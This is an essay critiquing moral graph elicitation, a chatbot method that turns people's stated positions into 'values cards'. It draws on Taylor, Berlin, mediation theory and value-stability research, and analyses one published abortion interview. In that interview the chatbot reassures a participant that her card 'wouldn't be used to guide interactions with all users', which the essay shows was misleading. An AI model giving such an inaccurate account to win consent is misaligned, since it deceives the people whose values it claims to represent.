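In *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom*, Askland explains that Taylor starts from the fact that some restrictions matter more than others. A rule against running in the corridor and a rule against praying both stop a pupil from doing something. We need some idea of what is important in human life to explain why the second rule takes away more freedom.

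People judge their own desires this way too. RSA's *Broken Britain unhappy Britain Charles Taylor to the rescue* (2011) describes Taylor's example of a man whose spiteful feelings and remarks keep him from a full relationship with someone he loves. Nobody is interfering with him, and he is doing what he feels like doing. But he could lose his spite without losing any part of who he is, so he can see it as an obstacle to his freedom.

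This man knows what is wrong with him, but Taylor argues that people who sometimes notice such desires may fail to notice others. A person therefore cannot be the final authority on what she really wants. She could be infallible about it only if there were nothing to be right or wrong about.

Moral graph elicitation builds on Taylor's theory of values, and it depends in particular on the conclusion that people do not have the last word on their own purposes. The chatbot keeps asking questions because a participant's first answer may not express what matters most to her. Someone who rejects that conclusion will see much less reason to ask the second and third questions.

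Taylor's argument is convincing as far as it goes, but Martin can be wrong about his purposes without anyone else knowing them better. Taylor himself held that people differ in what fulfils them, and that no official body could set them on the right course. An interviewer who has known Martin for only fifteen minutes can be wrong about him too.

Askland objects that Taylor conflates political freedom with personal freedom. If the value of a right to vote depended on whether voters were free of self-deception, nobody could be sure what the right was worth. The law mostly avoids this problem by judging actions, not motives. For example, a court can apply a community's standards of defamation to an article without asking whether the writer was being true to himself. A school board can likewise refuse Martin's request without a theory of his deeper self. *O que há de errado com a liberdade positiva?*,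 an article in Portuguese, makes the harsher criticism that Taylor's version of positive freedom leads back to the problems Berlin described.

Berlin had already granted that people can be wrong, so his dispute with Taylor leaves open who may correct them. The safest answer is that a restatement of what someone said is a guess until she accepts it, and that she may reject it and keep her first answer. Moral graph elicitation lets Martin reject any wording he dislikes, but he cannot keep his first answer, "Parents' rights!", as his value, however sure he is that he means it.

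### When a position is a claim

Suppose Martin says that the school has no right to take his daughter's phone. The mediator writes down that he needs to feel respected as a parent, and Martin agrees that he does. But his claim was about the school's authority. It may be true or false, and if it is true, it applies to every other family as well. The school could answer it by pointing to the law or by admitting that he is right. Once the mediator has recast the claim as a need for respect, the school can seem to have answered it just by sending a more polite letter.

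Some positions are claims about what is true or what people owe one another. Answering such a claim means accepting it or giving reasons against it. Even an accurate description of the speaker's needs or values does neither, so a mediator who responds only to that description has not answered the claim.

Berlin criticized a similar habit in political thought, writing that only "a very vulgar historical materialism" treats ideals as material interests in disguise. He also thought that political words make sense only in the context of the issues that divide the people who use them. "Parents' rights" gets its meaning from the dispute over whether parents or schools should decide, which a card about what Martin notices at home leaves out.

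When a claim is legal, shifting attention from the claim to the interests behind it can cost people money. An employee who says her employer owes her three months' wages probably also has an interest in financial security. A loan from the employer would serve that interest, but the employer would still owe her the wages. Mamo (2025) reports in *Three Ways of Looking at Dispute Resolution* that critics have long complained that relying on interests minimises the protection of legal rights. Mamo describes interest-based negotiation as neoliberal and individualistic, and contrasts it with a liberal approach based on rights and the state and a communitarian one based on relationships.

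In moral graph elicitation, the chatbot is designed to change the subject when a participant offers an ideological statement as a value, such as "Defund the Police" or "Abortion is Murder". Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. The chatbot turns to choices in the participant's own life, which the researchers say produces a value "more personal and relatable" than the slogan.

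It may well do so, but their definition also covers "Women should have the vote". If an interviewer had asked a suffragist about choices in her own life, she might have ended up with a card about dignity or courage. Many opponents of women's suffrage could have approved the same card, and women would still have had no vote.

Klingefjord and colleagues call a conflict "illusory" when one side's slogan clashes with the other side's value but its underlying value does not. The two sides' values can be compatible in this way while the original disagreement remains. Two people may both want a pregnant girl to find wise and experienced mentors but disagree about whether an abortion would kill a person with a right to life. At most one of them is right, and what the law should allow depends a great deal on which one.

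In the designers' defence, they asked only how a chatbot should advise the girl, not whether abortion is wrong. Someone who thinks abortion is murder still has to work out how to talk to her, and the interview may help with that. That person can approve their card without giving up their belief. Similarly, a mediator can tell Martin that the courts will decide what rights he has, and that the school needs a rule for Monday in the meantime.

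This is a good defence of asking the question, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the answers. If opponents approve the same card, they agree on some of what matters when advising the girl. That doesn't justify reporting that they agree about abortion or that their disagreement was never real. Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview, so readers can check how much of a participant's claim remained.

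### Speaking for a group

Provis (1996), in *Interests vs positions*, argues that negotiators who concentrate on interests and ignore positions can do more harm than good. One problem is that both words are ambiguous. A person's interests can be the things she cares about or the things that would benefit her, and these can differ, as when someone puts off a visit to the dentist. A mediator has to ask Martin what he cares about, but she may think she can work out what would benefit him without asking. She could call either of these "looking for his interests", and the second raises Berlin's worry again.

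A "position" can be an opening bid that a negotiator expects to give up, or it can be a lifelong conviction. Advice to look past positions is sensible for opening bids but may be insulting when applied to convictions.

Provis adds that some negotiations depend partly on people's values and perceptions, as well as their interests. Moral graph elicitation deals with part of this problem because it elicits values, but perceptions are harder to fit in. If Martin thinks the school takes his daughter for a liar, he is making a claim about the school, and it would help most to find out whether he is right.

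Positions also help negotiators communicate. The other side can learn from a definite demand what would end the dispute, and from each change in the demand what the negotiator may be willing to give up. This is harder to learn from a list of needs.

Provis also emphasises bargaining between groups, where negotiators represent people who are not present. Cutcher-Gershenfeld (1994), in *Bargaining over How*, writes that labour relations produce thousands of new bargaining teams every year. Unions elect their teams, and management selects its own. Suppose the nurses at a hospital elect a team to demand one nurse for every four patients. Afterwards, the nurses can easily check whether the team succeeded. If the team returns with a different package that supposedly serves their underlying interests, the nurses have to trust its judgment about what those interests are. Some will suspect that the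 team is covering up a defeat.

The demand also holds the nurses together. Some are exhausted, some are afraid of making a fatal mistake, and some want the hospital to create more jobs. Sunstein would call this an incompletely theorized agreement. If a mediator interviews them one by one, the hospital may learn that a better rota would satisfy the exhausted nurses, which would leave the rest with fewer allies. This is one way to understand another criticism that Mamo reports, that relying on interests corrodes group solidarity. Participants in moral graph elicitation also answer alone, so a position that people worked out together in a union or a church looks to the interviewer like one person's slogan.

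Defenders of focusing on interests can reply that representatives should ask their own members for their reasons. The nurses could tell their team that they want safe wards and leave it free to find something better than a fixed ratio. Trainers already teach interest-based bargaining to labour negotiators, as Cutcher-Gershenfeld describes, so representatives can use the method too. A rigid position can also hurt the members it is meant to protect. A union leader who has publicly promised to accept nothing less than one nurse for every four patients may have to turn down an offer that most of the nurses would like.

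This reply is compatible with Provis's criticism, which concerns negotiators who consider interests *to the exclusion of* positions. The nurses' team can look for a better arrangement, as long as it also tells the members what happened to the demand they voted for. It is less certain how well this works in practice, because the pairs in the laboratory studies did not have to persuade several hundred colleagues to ratify the deal.

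### Harmony and power

The anthropologist Laura Nader studied how people handled disputes in a Lebanese village and, over three decades, in the Mexican village of Talea. She became a leading critic of alternative dispute resolution, the use of mediation and similar procedures in place of courts. In *The Underside of Conflict Management*, Nader (2001) argues that alternative dispute resolution rests on a "harmony model" of law that denies the parties' unequal power and ignores social justice. *Harmony, Peacemaking, and Power* explains her term "coercive harmony", which means pressuring people or groups to limit their disputes. Nader saw the field as essentially a reaction against the 1960s movements for legal rights and access to justice.

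Suppose a landlord illegally turns off the heating. In court, his tenant can appeal to a rule that binds him whether or not he agrees, and if she wins, her neighbours can use the judgment. In mediation, she can get only what he is willing to accept, and he can wait longer than she can because he isn't cold. If the mediator asks about their needs, they may settle on two electric heaters. Both have consented to this, but the landlord has still broken the law, the neighbours are still cold, and they have no public ruling showing that they have a case.

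Nader's remedy was to expand the formal legal system so that more people could seek redress for more kinds of complaint. According to *A Life in the Law* (2005), she once proposed this to a gathering interested in alternatives to the courts. The audience was baffled and derisive, and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn came to the podium waving his arms.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues in *Agonistics* (2013) that every social order expresses relations of power, so people should give up looking for a consensus that excludes nobody. Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, explains that Mouffe accuses Rawls and Habermas of refusing to acknowledge conflict and pluralism. She prefers an "agonistic" democracy, in which opponents fight over real alternatives but accept each other's right to do so.

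If Mouffe is right, any reported consensus has excluded something. In the moral graph trial, the interviews turned statements about who should have power into statements about what a person attends to, and participants compared values only after that. Berlin remarked that if people agreed on their ends, only technical questions would remain, and experts or machines could settle them, but he did not expect such agreement. *Against 'engineers of human souls'* finds in his early writings a fear that technocratic management would displace politics in Western democracies too.

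Nader's fieldwork shows that harmony can also help the weak. *Personal Encounters with the Work of Laura Nader* (2005) quotes her conclusion that the ideology of harmony in Talea came out of nearly five hundred years of colonial encounter, but was also a strategy for resisting the state's political and cultural dominance. Villagers who settle their own quarrels give officials less reason to interfere. Elsewhere, going to court may cost too much, and the tenant may reasonably prefer two heaters tonight to a judgment in the spring.

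Mouffe accepts that democracy also needs some consensus. In Electra's *Agonistic democracy and populism*, she says it cannot survive without allegiance to certain ethical and political values and the institutions that embody them. She adds that citizens must still be able to choose between real alternatives. By this standard, Anna and Martin can look for a shared value without harm, as long as the school does not use it as an excuse to cancel a vote on the phone rule.

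The designers of moral graph elicitation sensibly advise against using it for conflicts over power, but someone has to decide which conflicts those are. "Parents' rights!" sounds like a claim about who should have power over Martin's daughter. The chatbot treats it as a slogan and asks what is behind it, so before Martin can explain, the designers have in effect decided that his conflict is not about power.

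Concern about power can also be a reason to question what people say. A cleaner who tells her union that she is content with her pay may mean it, or she may have learned not to expect more. Taylor had people like her in mind when he wrote about someone too afraid to break with a norm she has absorbed but that does not really reflect her. Her employer benefits if nobody asks why she is content. Berlin's argument is a reason for the union to ask her carefully and to believe her if she gives the same answer again.

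### Slogans, false beliefs and opening bids

People also say things they have hardly thought about, and Klingefjord and colleagues designed their interview partly for well-meaning people who have picked up a slogan. If Martin got "Parents' rights!" from a bumper sticker last week, it would be strange to treat it as his settled judgment. Asking him what he means is a normal way of taking him seriously. He may answer with a better version of the same claim, and the mediator should be ready for that.

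Other positions rest on false information. Perhaps Martin opposes the locked cupboard because he has heard that nobody answers the school's phone at lunchtime, when in fact the secretary does. He has said exactly what he wants, so the mediator can tell him about the secretary and ask whether he still objects. She doesn't need to interview him about his values.

According to EDR Blog's *Interests, positions, and conflict* (2022), people also tend to begin a conflict by focusing on a particular solution that seems likely to satisfy them, which can lead to a dead end. Follett's two library readers would have reached one if they had kept arguing about whether to open the window.

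Some people don't expect anyone to take them at their word. The two representatives in Follett's wage dispute can hardly have expected the employers to pay the minimum they demanded. They had good reason to hide what the girls would accept, but they might have told a mediator in private.

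## Do people have settled values to find?

The two representatives in Follett's wage dispute probably knew what the girls would accept and chose not to say. Someone asked about her values may have no answer to withhold, because she has never worked one out. An interview can then give her a clear statement of a value that she did not hold in that form beforehand.

### Found, built, or a bit of both

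Perhaps people have values before the interview, and a careful interviewer finds them. Martin would then have valued trusting his daughter long before anyone asked, and his card could describe that value accurately or inaccurately. "Underlying" would also be the right word for the value, because it helps explain why he opposes the ban.

People may instead build their values while they answer. In that case, Martin came to the interview with a dislike of the ban and some memories of his daughter, and he and the chatbot formed the value "trusting a child with responsibility" from them. He might be glad of this value and live by it afterward. But he opposed the ban before he held the value, so it cannot have been his reason, and calling it "underlying" would misdescribe how he reached his position.

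A middle view is that people have general values and build the details when they need them. Martin has cared about his daughter's independence for years, but he has never considered how many disturbed lessons it is worth, or whether the same trust extends to Anna's son. On this view, his general concern underlies his position, while the scope and wording of the card are a proposal he has accepted.

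In his 1991 essay *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compared assumptions about whether people already know what they want. Some researchers assume that people have an answer ready for almost any question about what they want, and so risk reading too much into a hasty reply. Others assume that people have a few basic values and must work out the rest, and these researchers risk reading too little into a considered reply. Fischhoff thought people were more likely to have answers ready on familiar matters whose consequences they had experienced. His *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (2006) describes how people work out a value for a specific question from more general basic values.

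In "What is Human Agency?", Charles Taylor argued that people who put their values into words are trying to be faithful to a largely inarticulate sense of what matters, and that finding the words changes that sense. His argument therefore doesn't support the idea that a values card in moral graph elicitation simply records values the person already had.

### Preferences that change with the question

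The best-known evidence that people build their preferences comes from gambling. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets in chips worth 25 cents each. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, gives this pair:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips | +9 chips |
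| Long shot | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips | +9 chips |

Each person chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The two bets were about equally popular, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, because the person's ranking of the bets reverses between choosing and pricing. Experimenters could get people who persisted in it to keep handing over money without ever playing a bet, which made them "money pumps".

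Slovic explains that when people choose between bets, they look mainly at the chance of winning. When they set a price for a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not precisely, so the 79-chip prize leads them to set a higher price. Neither question gets people to consult a list of prices they already have.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result by testing explanations that would have left economic theory intact, including that participants behaved oddly because psychologists were running the experiment. The reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently acquire consistent preferences with practice, even if they don't have them at the start.

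Slovic also describes a problem about road safety, which comes closer to testing people's values than a bet does. One programme saved more lives than another but cost more for each life saved, and 67% of people chose it. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

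Both groups presumably cared about lives and public money, so it would be strange to conclude that they had no values. The form of the question affected how much each consideration counted, because people who have to choose tend to favour the option that is better on the most important consideration, since that choice is easier to justify. If a mediator makes Anna choose between attention and trust, she may pick attention without hesitation. But if the mediator asks how many disrupted lessons she would accept so that pupils can practise self-control, her answer may imply a different ranking.

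*Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, argues that designers of surveys about what people would pay to protect nature should work as architects, helping to build a defensible statement of value, rather than as archaeologists uncovering something buried. If the comparison is right, whoever designs a values interview is partly responsible for the values that come out of it, as an architect is for a house.

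### Values without reasons

People may hold a value firmly but struggle to give reasons for it. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) tested whether values are truisms, meaning beliefs that most people in a culture share and few question. They predicted that people who had never needed to defend a value would change it after looking for reasons, because they would be finding out for the first time what reasons they had.

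In their first experiment, analysing the reasons for particular values caused people to change those values. In the second, it did so only when the researchers had not supplied supporting arguments. In the third, the effect appeared across a range of personal differences. Values rated after the analysis there were also a poorer guide to people's related attitudes than values rated before it, but only among high self-monitors, who adjust how they present themselves to suit the company.

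So asking "why?" is riskier than Fisher and Ury's advice suggests. A mediator who asks Martin why he values trust may change how much he values it, and for some people the first answer is the better guide. Moral graph elicitation may partly avoid the problem by asking for a story and what the person noticed, instead of a justification. Testing this would require a version of Maio and Olson's experiment that uses those questions.

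Finding reasons can also strengthen a value. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, had some participants build a defence of equality before reading a message against it. The message persuaded them less than it persuaded participants who had prepared nothing. A good interview could likewise leave Martin better able to defend his trust in his daughter. That may help him, but it also means the interviewer has changed what she set out to record.

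Studies of moral dumbfounding seem to go further and suggest that people's reasons have little to do with their judgments. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described the effect in an unpublished paper in 2000. They told a small group of students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most thought it was wrong. When students mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both. Many gave up their reasons but kept their judgment, and some said they couldn't explain it. Haidt inferred that intuition usually produces the judgment and that people look for reasons afterwards.

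Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). Many participants did not believe the brother and sister would escape harm, so the interviewer had not answered their objection. Others thought incest was wrong in itself. When Royzman and colleagues excluded people with either reason, hardly anyone still counted as dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire does not prove it guided the judgment. They checked whether people also stated the reason unprompted and applied it consistently elsewhere. Few did, and under this stricter test dumbfounding reappeared.

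The dispute affects how an interviewer should interpret someone running out of reasons. Someone who says that incest is just wrong has given no further justification, but she may have reached a value, something she honours for its own sake. The interviewer should not take either silence after the fifth "why?" or a fluent answer as proof of whether she holds such a value.

### Asking the same people again

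If people made up their values each time they were asked, their answers a year apart would have little in common. Most researchers who study this use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which sorts values into broad kinds such as benevolence, security, power and self-direction. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of these values seven times.

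Leijen and colleagues correlated people's scores from one survey to the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that earlier answers did not help predict later ones. The average was 0.53 between consecutive surveys and 0.44 over the full twelve years. They also compared how each person ordered the nine values in 2008 and 2020. That correlation averaged 0.61, with baby boomers (0.64) more consistent than millennials (0.48).

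Slow change doesn't seem to explain most of the inconsistency, because surveys three years apart correlated at 0.53, about the same as surveys one year apart (0.53 and 0.55). A simple model fits these figures well. If lasting values account for 56% of the differences between people in any one survey, and those values correlate at 0.98 from one year to the next, then surveys should correlate at 0.55 after one year, 0.53 after three and 0.44 after twelve.

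On this reading, something in people is very stable, and a single survey captures only a little over half of it. The rest of what the survey measures could be mood, careless reading or values that people built on the spot, and the model cannot separate these. Young people may also have fewer settled values. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* analyses German panel data in which correlations between surveys were about 0.50 when participants were in their twenties and rose to between 0.64 and 0.72 for some values in later surveys.

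Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, had 101 people rank ten of Schwartz's values twice, only minutes apart, which is too little time for anyone's values to change much. Agreement between the two rankings averaged 0.47 on a scale where 1 means the same order, so about 12 of the 45 pairs of values swapped places on average. The top value changed in 54% of cases, and the sixth-place value changed in 81%.

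Better questions made people's answers much more consistent. Another 100 people saw five or six values at a time and picked only the most and least important. When Liang and colleagues combined these choices into an order, the average agreement between the two attempts was 0.69. People seem to know which values matter most and least to them, but have much weaker opinions about the ones in between.

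The wording of the values also affected people's answers. A third of the participants saw different labels the second time, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" in place of "benevolence". For rankings, agreement was 0.55 with the same labels and 0.31 with different ones. For choices of the most and least important values, it was 0.82 and 0.41. Schwartz had used both sets of labels for the same ten values, but many people evidently took them to mean different things. The title that a language model puts on a values card could therefore affect who approves it.

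Talking to a language model may change people's answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured participants' priorities in three phases, with different questions each time. It found that the conversation temporarily shifted people towards personal values such as independence and success, and away from social ones such as tradition and care for others. People could still have broadly lasting values despite a temporary shift. But the card from a values interview is written during the conversation, when the shift would be affecting their answers.

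### Do the answers predict behaviour?

If a value guides what someone does, the interview probably didn't create it. According to *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019), personal values reliably predict attitudes and behaviour across situations, although the links vary considerably between cultures and contexts.

The links between values and behaviour also vary by value. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz found that they were strong for tradition and stimulation, moderate for power and self-direction, and only marginal for benevolence, security, conformity and achievement. They suggested that social pressure weakens the link, since people may help a colleague because everyone expects it, whether or not they care much about helping. A card about kindness could therefore be sincere and still give little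 idea of how the person who wrote it differs from other people.

Asking people for more precise answers does not necessarily produce better ones. Many researchers had preferred rankings to ratings because ranking forces people to separate values they regard as similar. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had the same people rank and rate 42 values, and the ratings had better predictive validity. One explanation is that ranking requires distinctions people have never made, so they make some up.

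### Values inferred from a month of chat

A researcher could try to avoid leading questions by not asking about values at all. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a curious friend. Each person sent it an average of 159 messages about work, food, friends and whatever else came up. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a standard 57-question values questionnaire, which the participants also filled in themselves.

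On a six-point scale, the model gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Each participant then saw a chart based on their own answers and one based on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 participants thought the chart from their own answers represented their values better, and the other five preferred the model's.

With so few participants, the true share of people who would prefer their own chart could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. The participants were all in their twenties, when values are less stable, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks. The comparison is some evidence that people recognise themselves more readily in their own answers than in a model's guesses. It cannot show which chart was accurate, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge this by separating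 perceived from actual alignment. It also doesn't help decide whether values are found or built, because someone who built her values while filling in the questionnaire would also recognise them in the chart.

The five people who preferred the model's chart give reason not to treat the questionnaire as the truth. One had misread some of the questions. Another, from Korea, thought she had chosen middling answers out of cultural habit.

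One participant had rated himself 5 out of 6 for caring whether his country was secure and stable. The model gave him 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. When he read its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Perhaps he had never cared much, and the model's score was more accurate than his own. Or perhaps he had cared all along, and changed his mind because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues lean towards the second reading and call it automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine. Any method that relies on people to approve a model's wording raises the same concern. People will sometimes even defend an answer that an experimenter has secretly swapped for their own, an effect known as choice blindness.

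Human readers would not necessarily do better. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six experts each read the same 12 interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families, and picked out the most prominent values. Their agreement was 0.389, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An interview can contain a lot about a person's values without making clear what they are.

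### What an interview could find

The evidence fits the middle view best. An interviewer can plausibly find the broad concerns that a person has acted on many times, especially those she ranks highest or lowest. Martin has been deciding how far to trust his daughter since she learned to cross the road, so he can probably say something definite about it. Other groups of people may not rank trust the same way.

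An interviewer is much less likely to find a settled order among someone's middle-ranked values, an exact rate at which they would trade one value for another, or a rule for a situation they have never faced. Similarly, according to the subtitle of *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), interviews elicit traits but not decision policies.

Few of the 500 participants in the moral graph trial can have considered before how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl about an abortion. The women who had faced that decision themselves may have had settled values for the interview to find. Many of the others were probably extending a general concern to a new case, so their cards would be better described as considered proposals than as underlying values. The graph's arrows, which record when one value should give way to another, depend on the kind of detail that people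 are most likely to construct when asked.

The trial interviewed each participant once, so it could not measure how much a person's card would vary from day to day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which the same people attended ten sessions over two weeks and answered the same questions about who should receive a scarce kidney, with only the order of presentation changing. The researchers warn that when answers are unstable, an AI tool that learns from them can end up misaligned with the people who gave them.

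Repeated interviews would help separate people's lasting values from what a particular conversation produced. If one interview were as noisy as one of the Dutch surveys, 56% of the differences between people would reflect lasting values. Averaging three interviews would raise this to about 79%, by the standard formula for repeated measurements. Designers could also compare a person's cards. If Martin wrote about trust every time but applied it to all children in March and only to his own daughter in May, they would know to rely on the part about trust more than the part about whom it applies to.

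Martin might also repeat himself because he remembered the first card. A second interviewer could reduce this risk by waiting a few months, keeping the old card out of sight and starting from a different subject. If he talks about trust again when she asks about bicycles and pocket money, he probably cared about it before anyone interviewed him. If he brings it up only when she mentions phones, the first interviewer may have helped him form that value.

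## Is the restated value still the person's own?

An interviewer can accurately record a value that they helped the person form during the conversation, or misstate one the person has held for years. To tell which happened, a reader needs both the conversation and the values card written from it. Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview from the moral graph trial, along with its card. This is a demanding case because the interview began with the answer that their software rated the most ideological of all the answers to the abortion question.

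### From "murder" to "Religious Adherence"

The participant, a Christian woman, wrote that the girl considering an abortion should do what Jesus would want and not go through with it. Her reasons were that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that the girl would be committing murder. The chatbot replied that she seemed to see life as sacred and to believe in acting on religious teachings, and asked for a story about a decision she had based on these values. She responded by citing the commandment against killing and said God had never exempted babies from it.

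From then on, the chatbot asked about her faith and no longer mentioned the sanctity of life. She recalled thinking she was pregnant in college and said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Since then she had matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. The chatbot concluded that she valued "maturation and reflection" and the changes in perspective they can bring. But she thought she had been wrong about abortion and was now right, and she had not praised changes in perspective in general. A woman who had changed her mind in the opposite direction could have received the same summary.

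She then said that she now thinks about how others would feel, and that in college she had not considered the full outcome of her actions. She also said the Bible tells Christians what to do in almost any circumstance, which the chatbot restated as consulting religious texts. It then showed her a card titled "Religious Adherence", with the instruction that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card listed four things to attend to: situations where those beliefs guide a decision, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. She had mentioned fear, worry and confidence, but not loyalty or blessing.

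She approved the card only for Christian users. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own, because Jesus is the only way to God. The chatbot told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She refused again, saying she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot then asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." It thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript ends without a revised card.

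| What she said | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The baby has a soul and feels pain, so abortion is murder | Disappears after the chatbot's first reply |
| God's commandment against killing covers babies | Becomes a general reference to her faith |
| She was wrong to be pro-choice | Becomes a liking for reflection, then disappears |
| People should consider others' feelings and the full outcome | The card keeps only the consequences of not following one's religion |
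| Christians should look to the Bible | Widens to any user's religious beliefs |
| ChatGPT should not support other religions | Missing from the card, although she raised it three times |

Her main claim, that abortion kills someone, is a belief about what a fetus is. The interview is meant to elicit what people attend to when they choose, so the card had no obvious place for that belief. The card did include her advice to follow the Bible, but in a form so broad that it conflicted with her religion. Martin might not notice if a card extended his trust to every child, but this woman saw the mistake at once and said so.

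The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading. Participants were helping to decide how ChatGPT should answer other people, and the designers planned to train a model on the highest-ranked cards. If hers had been among them, it would have guided conversations with strangers. Nothing in the trial would have tailored ChatGPT to her. Berlin warned about rulers who credit people with consent they never gave. This participant did consent, but after the chatbot had misdescribed the card's purpose.

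Klingefjord and colleagues treated women who had considered an abortion as having relevant expertise, and she would probably have counted as one. But her card doesn't include the lesson she drew from that experience, which was that she had been wrong.

### What became of her card

Klingefjord and colleagues regard one participant's card, "Religious Adherence", as much less ideological than her first message, and they say the moral graph can go further. Her card became part of a branch about religion, where the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that card, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

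The participant had never mentioned conscience. In her account, the Bible provides the answer, and her own judgment in college had led her towards something she now considers murder. If the girl prayed, reflected and decided in good conscience to have the abortion, she would be acting in keeping with the winning card, but in the participant's eyes she would have broken a commandment. Many Christians give conscience great weight, so the card may describe other people in that branch well, but it differs from her account of how a Christian should decide.

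Edelman and colleagues summarise interviews of this kind in their 2025 paper. They write that people who began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned to other considerations on reflection, such as chances for the girl to consult trusted mentors with more life experience, and ways to connect her choice to her personal relationship with faith and conscience. Some participants may well have said such things. In the published interview, however, the woman mentioned neither mentors nor conscience, and her reflections led her back to the Bible. The example about faith and conscience is much closer to the card that beat hers than to her own.

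The woman in the transcript never withdrew anything she had said against abortion. But a reader who saw only the summary would conclude that people who cite the Bible against abortion, when questioned carefully, come round to advice that supporters of abortion rights could also give.

### The designers' defence

The card is a reasonable but limited answer to the designers' narrow question about advising the girl. The girl is a Christian, so the participant's condition holds in her case, and a chatbot that helped her follow her faith would do some of what the participant wanted.

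Klingefjord and colleagues also distinguish a person's ideological stance from the values that led her to adopt it. Someone might oppose hierarchies because she values hearing from people without power, or because she values efficiency and thinks large hierarchies are wasteful. A card can record the value without contradicting the stance. People also adopt stances under peer pressure or to belong, and in those cases they may learn something new about themselves from the interview.

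The Meaning Alignment Institute's best evidence that the restated values are still the participants' own is that participants seem to agree. It reports that participants said their cards represented what they cared about even better than their first responses did, and that Republicans endorsed the values they submitted and voted for more strongly than Democrats did. If the interview had been shifting conservatives toward liberal values, one would expect conservatives to object to the results.

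The designers also deserve credit for publishing the transcript, their prompts and their data. An ordinary poll leaves no record of what people wanted to say before they ticked a box, so nobody can check what it missed.

The distinction between stance and value works well when a value led to the stance. This woman's stance, however, seems to depend on a belief about the fetus. If she came to think that a fetus has no soul and feels no pain, she might change her mind about abortion while adhering to her religion as firmly as before. "Religious Adherence" would then describe her equally well before and after the change, so it can hardly be the reason for her stance.

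### How participants rated the process

In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, which suggests that it affected them. This clarity is welcome, but someone who gains it during an interview has done more than report what she thought when she arrived.

Among participants whose card the software had merged with an existing one, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well, and Klingefjord and colleagues think they can raise this to 99%. People who approved an existing card were approving a text based on someone else's interview.

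This may mean that people share values more often than they realise, or that they will approve any sensible card in roughly the right area. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated the second possibility in 1949 by giving all his students the same personality profile and letting each believe it was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Values cards are more specific than Forer's profile, so the effect should be weaker. The trial could have measured it by showing people their personal card and the merged card side by side, without labels, and asking which was closer to their own values.

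Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison exercises on Pol.is, each with 300 participants. One repeated Anthropic's exercise in choosing rules for a chatbot. The other used the abortion question and started with 25 first answers from the interviews. Moral graph elicitation scored higher on every question they compared, including whether participants felt that their values expressed what they cared about.

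People who have spent fifteen minutes with an attentive interviewer are likely to feel better represented than people who have voted on strangers' statements. This is a real advantage over Pol.is, but it isn't evidence that the cards are accurate. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an AI interviewer as polite, motivating, clear and impartial, even though they knew it was a machine. The chatbot in the published abortion interview was also polite, thanking the participant in six of its ten replies.

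Another figure from the trial, 89%, is harder to interpret because it is described in three different ways. In their results, Klingefjord and colleagues write that they showed participants their own value next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and that 89% agreed their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, they report that 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Edelman and colleagues write that 89% thought both the process and the output were fair, even if their value did not win.

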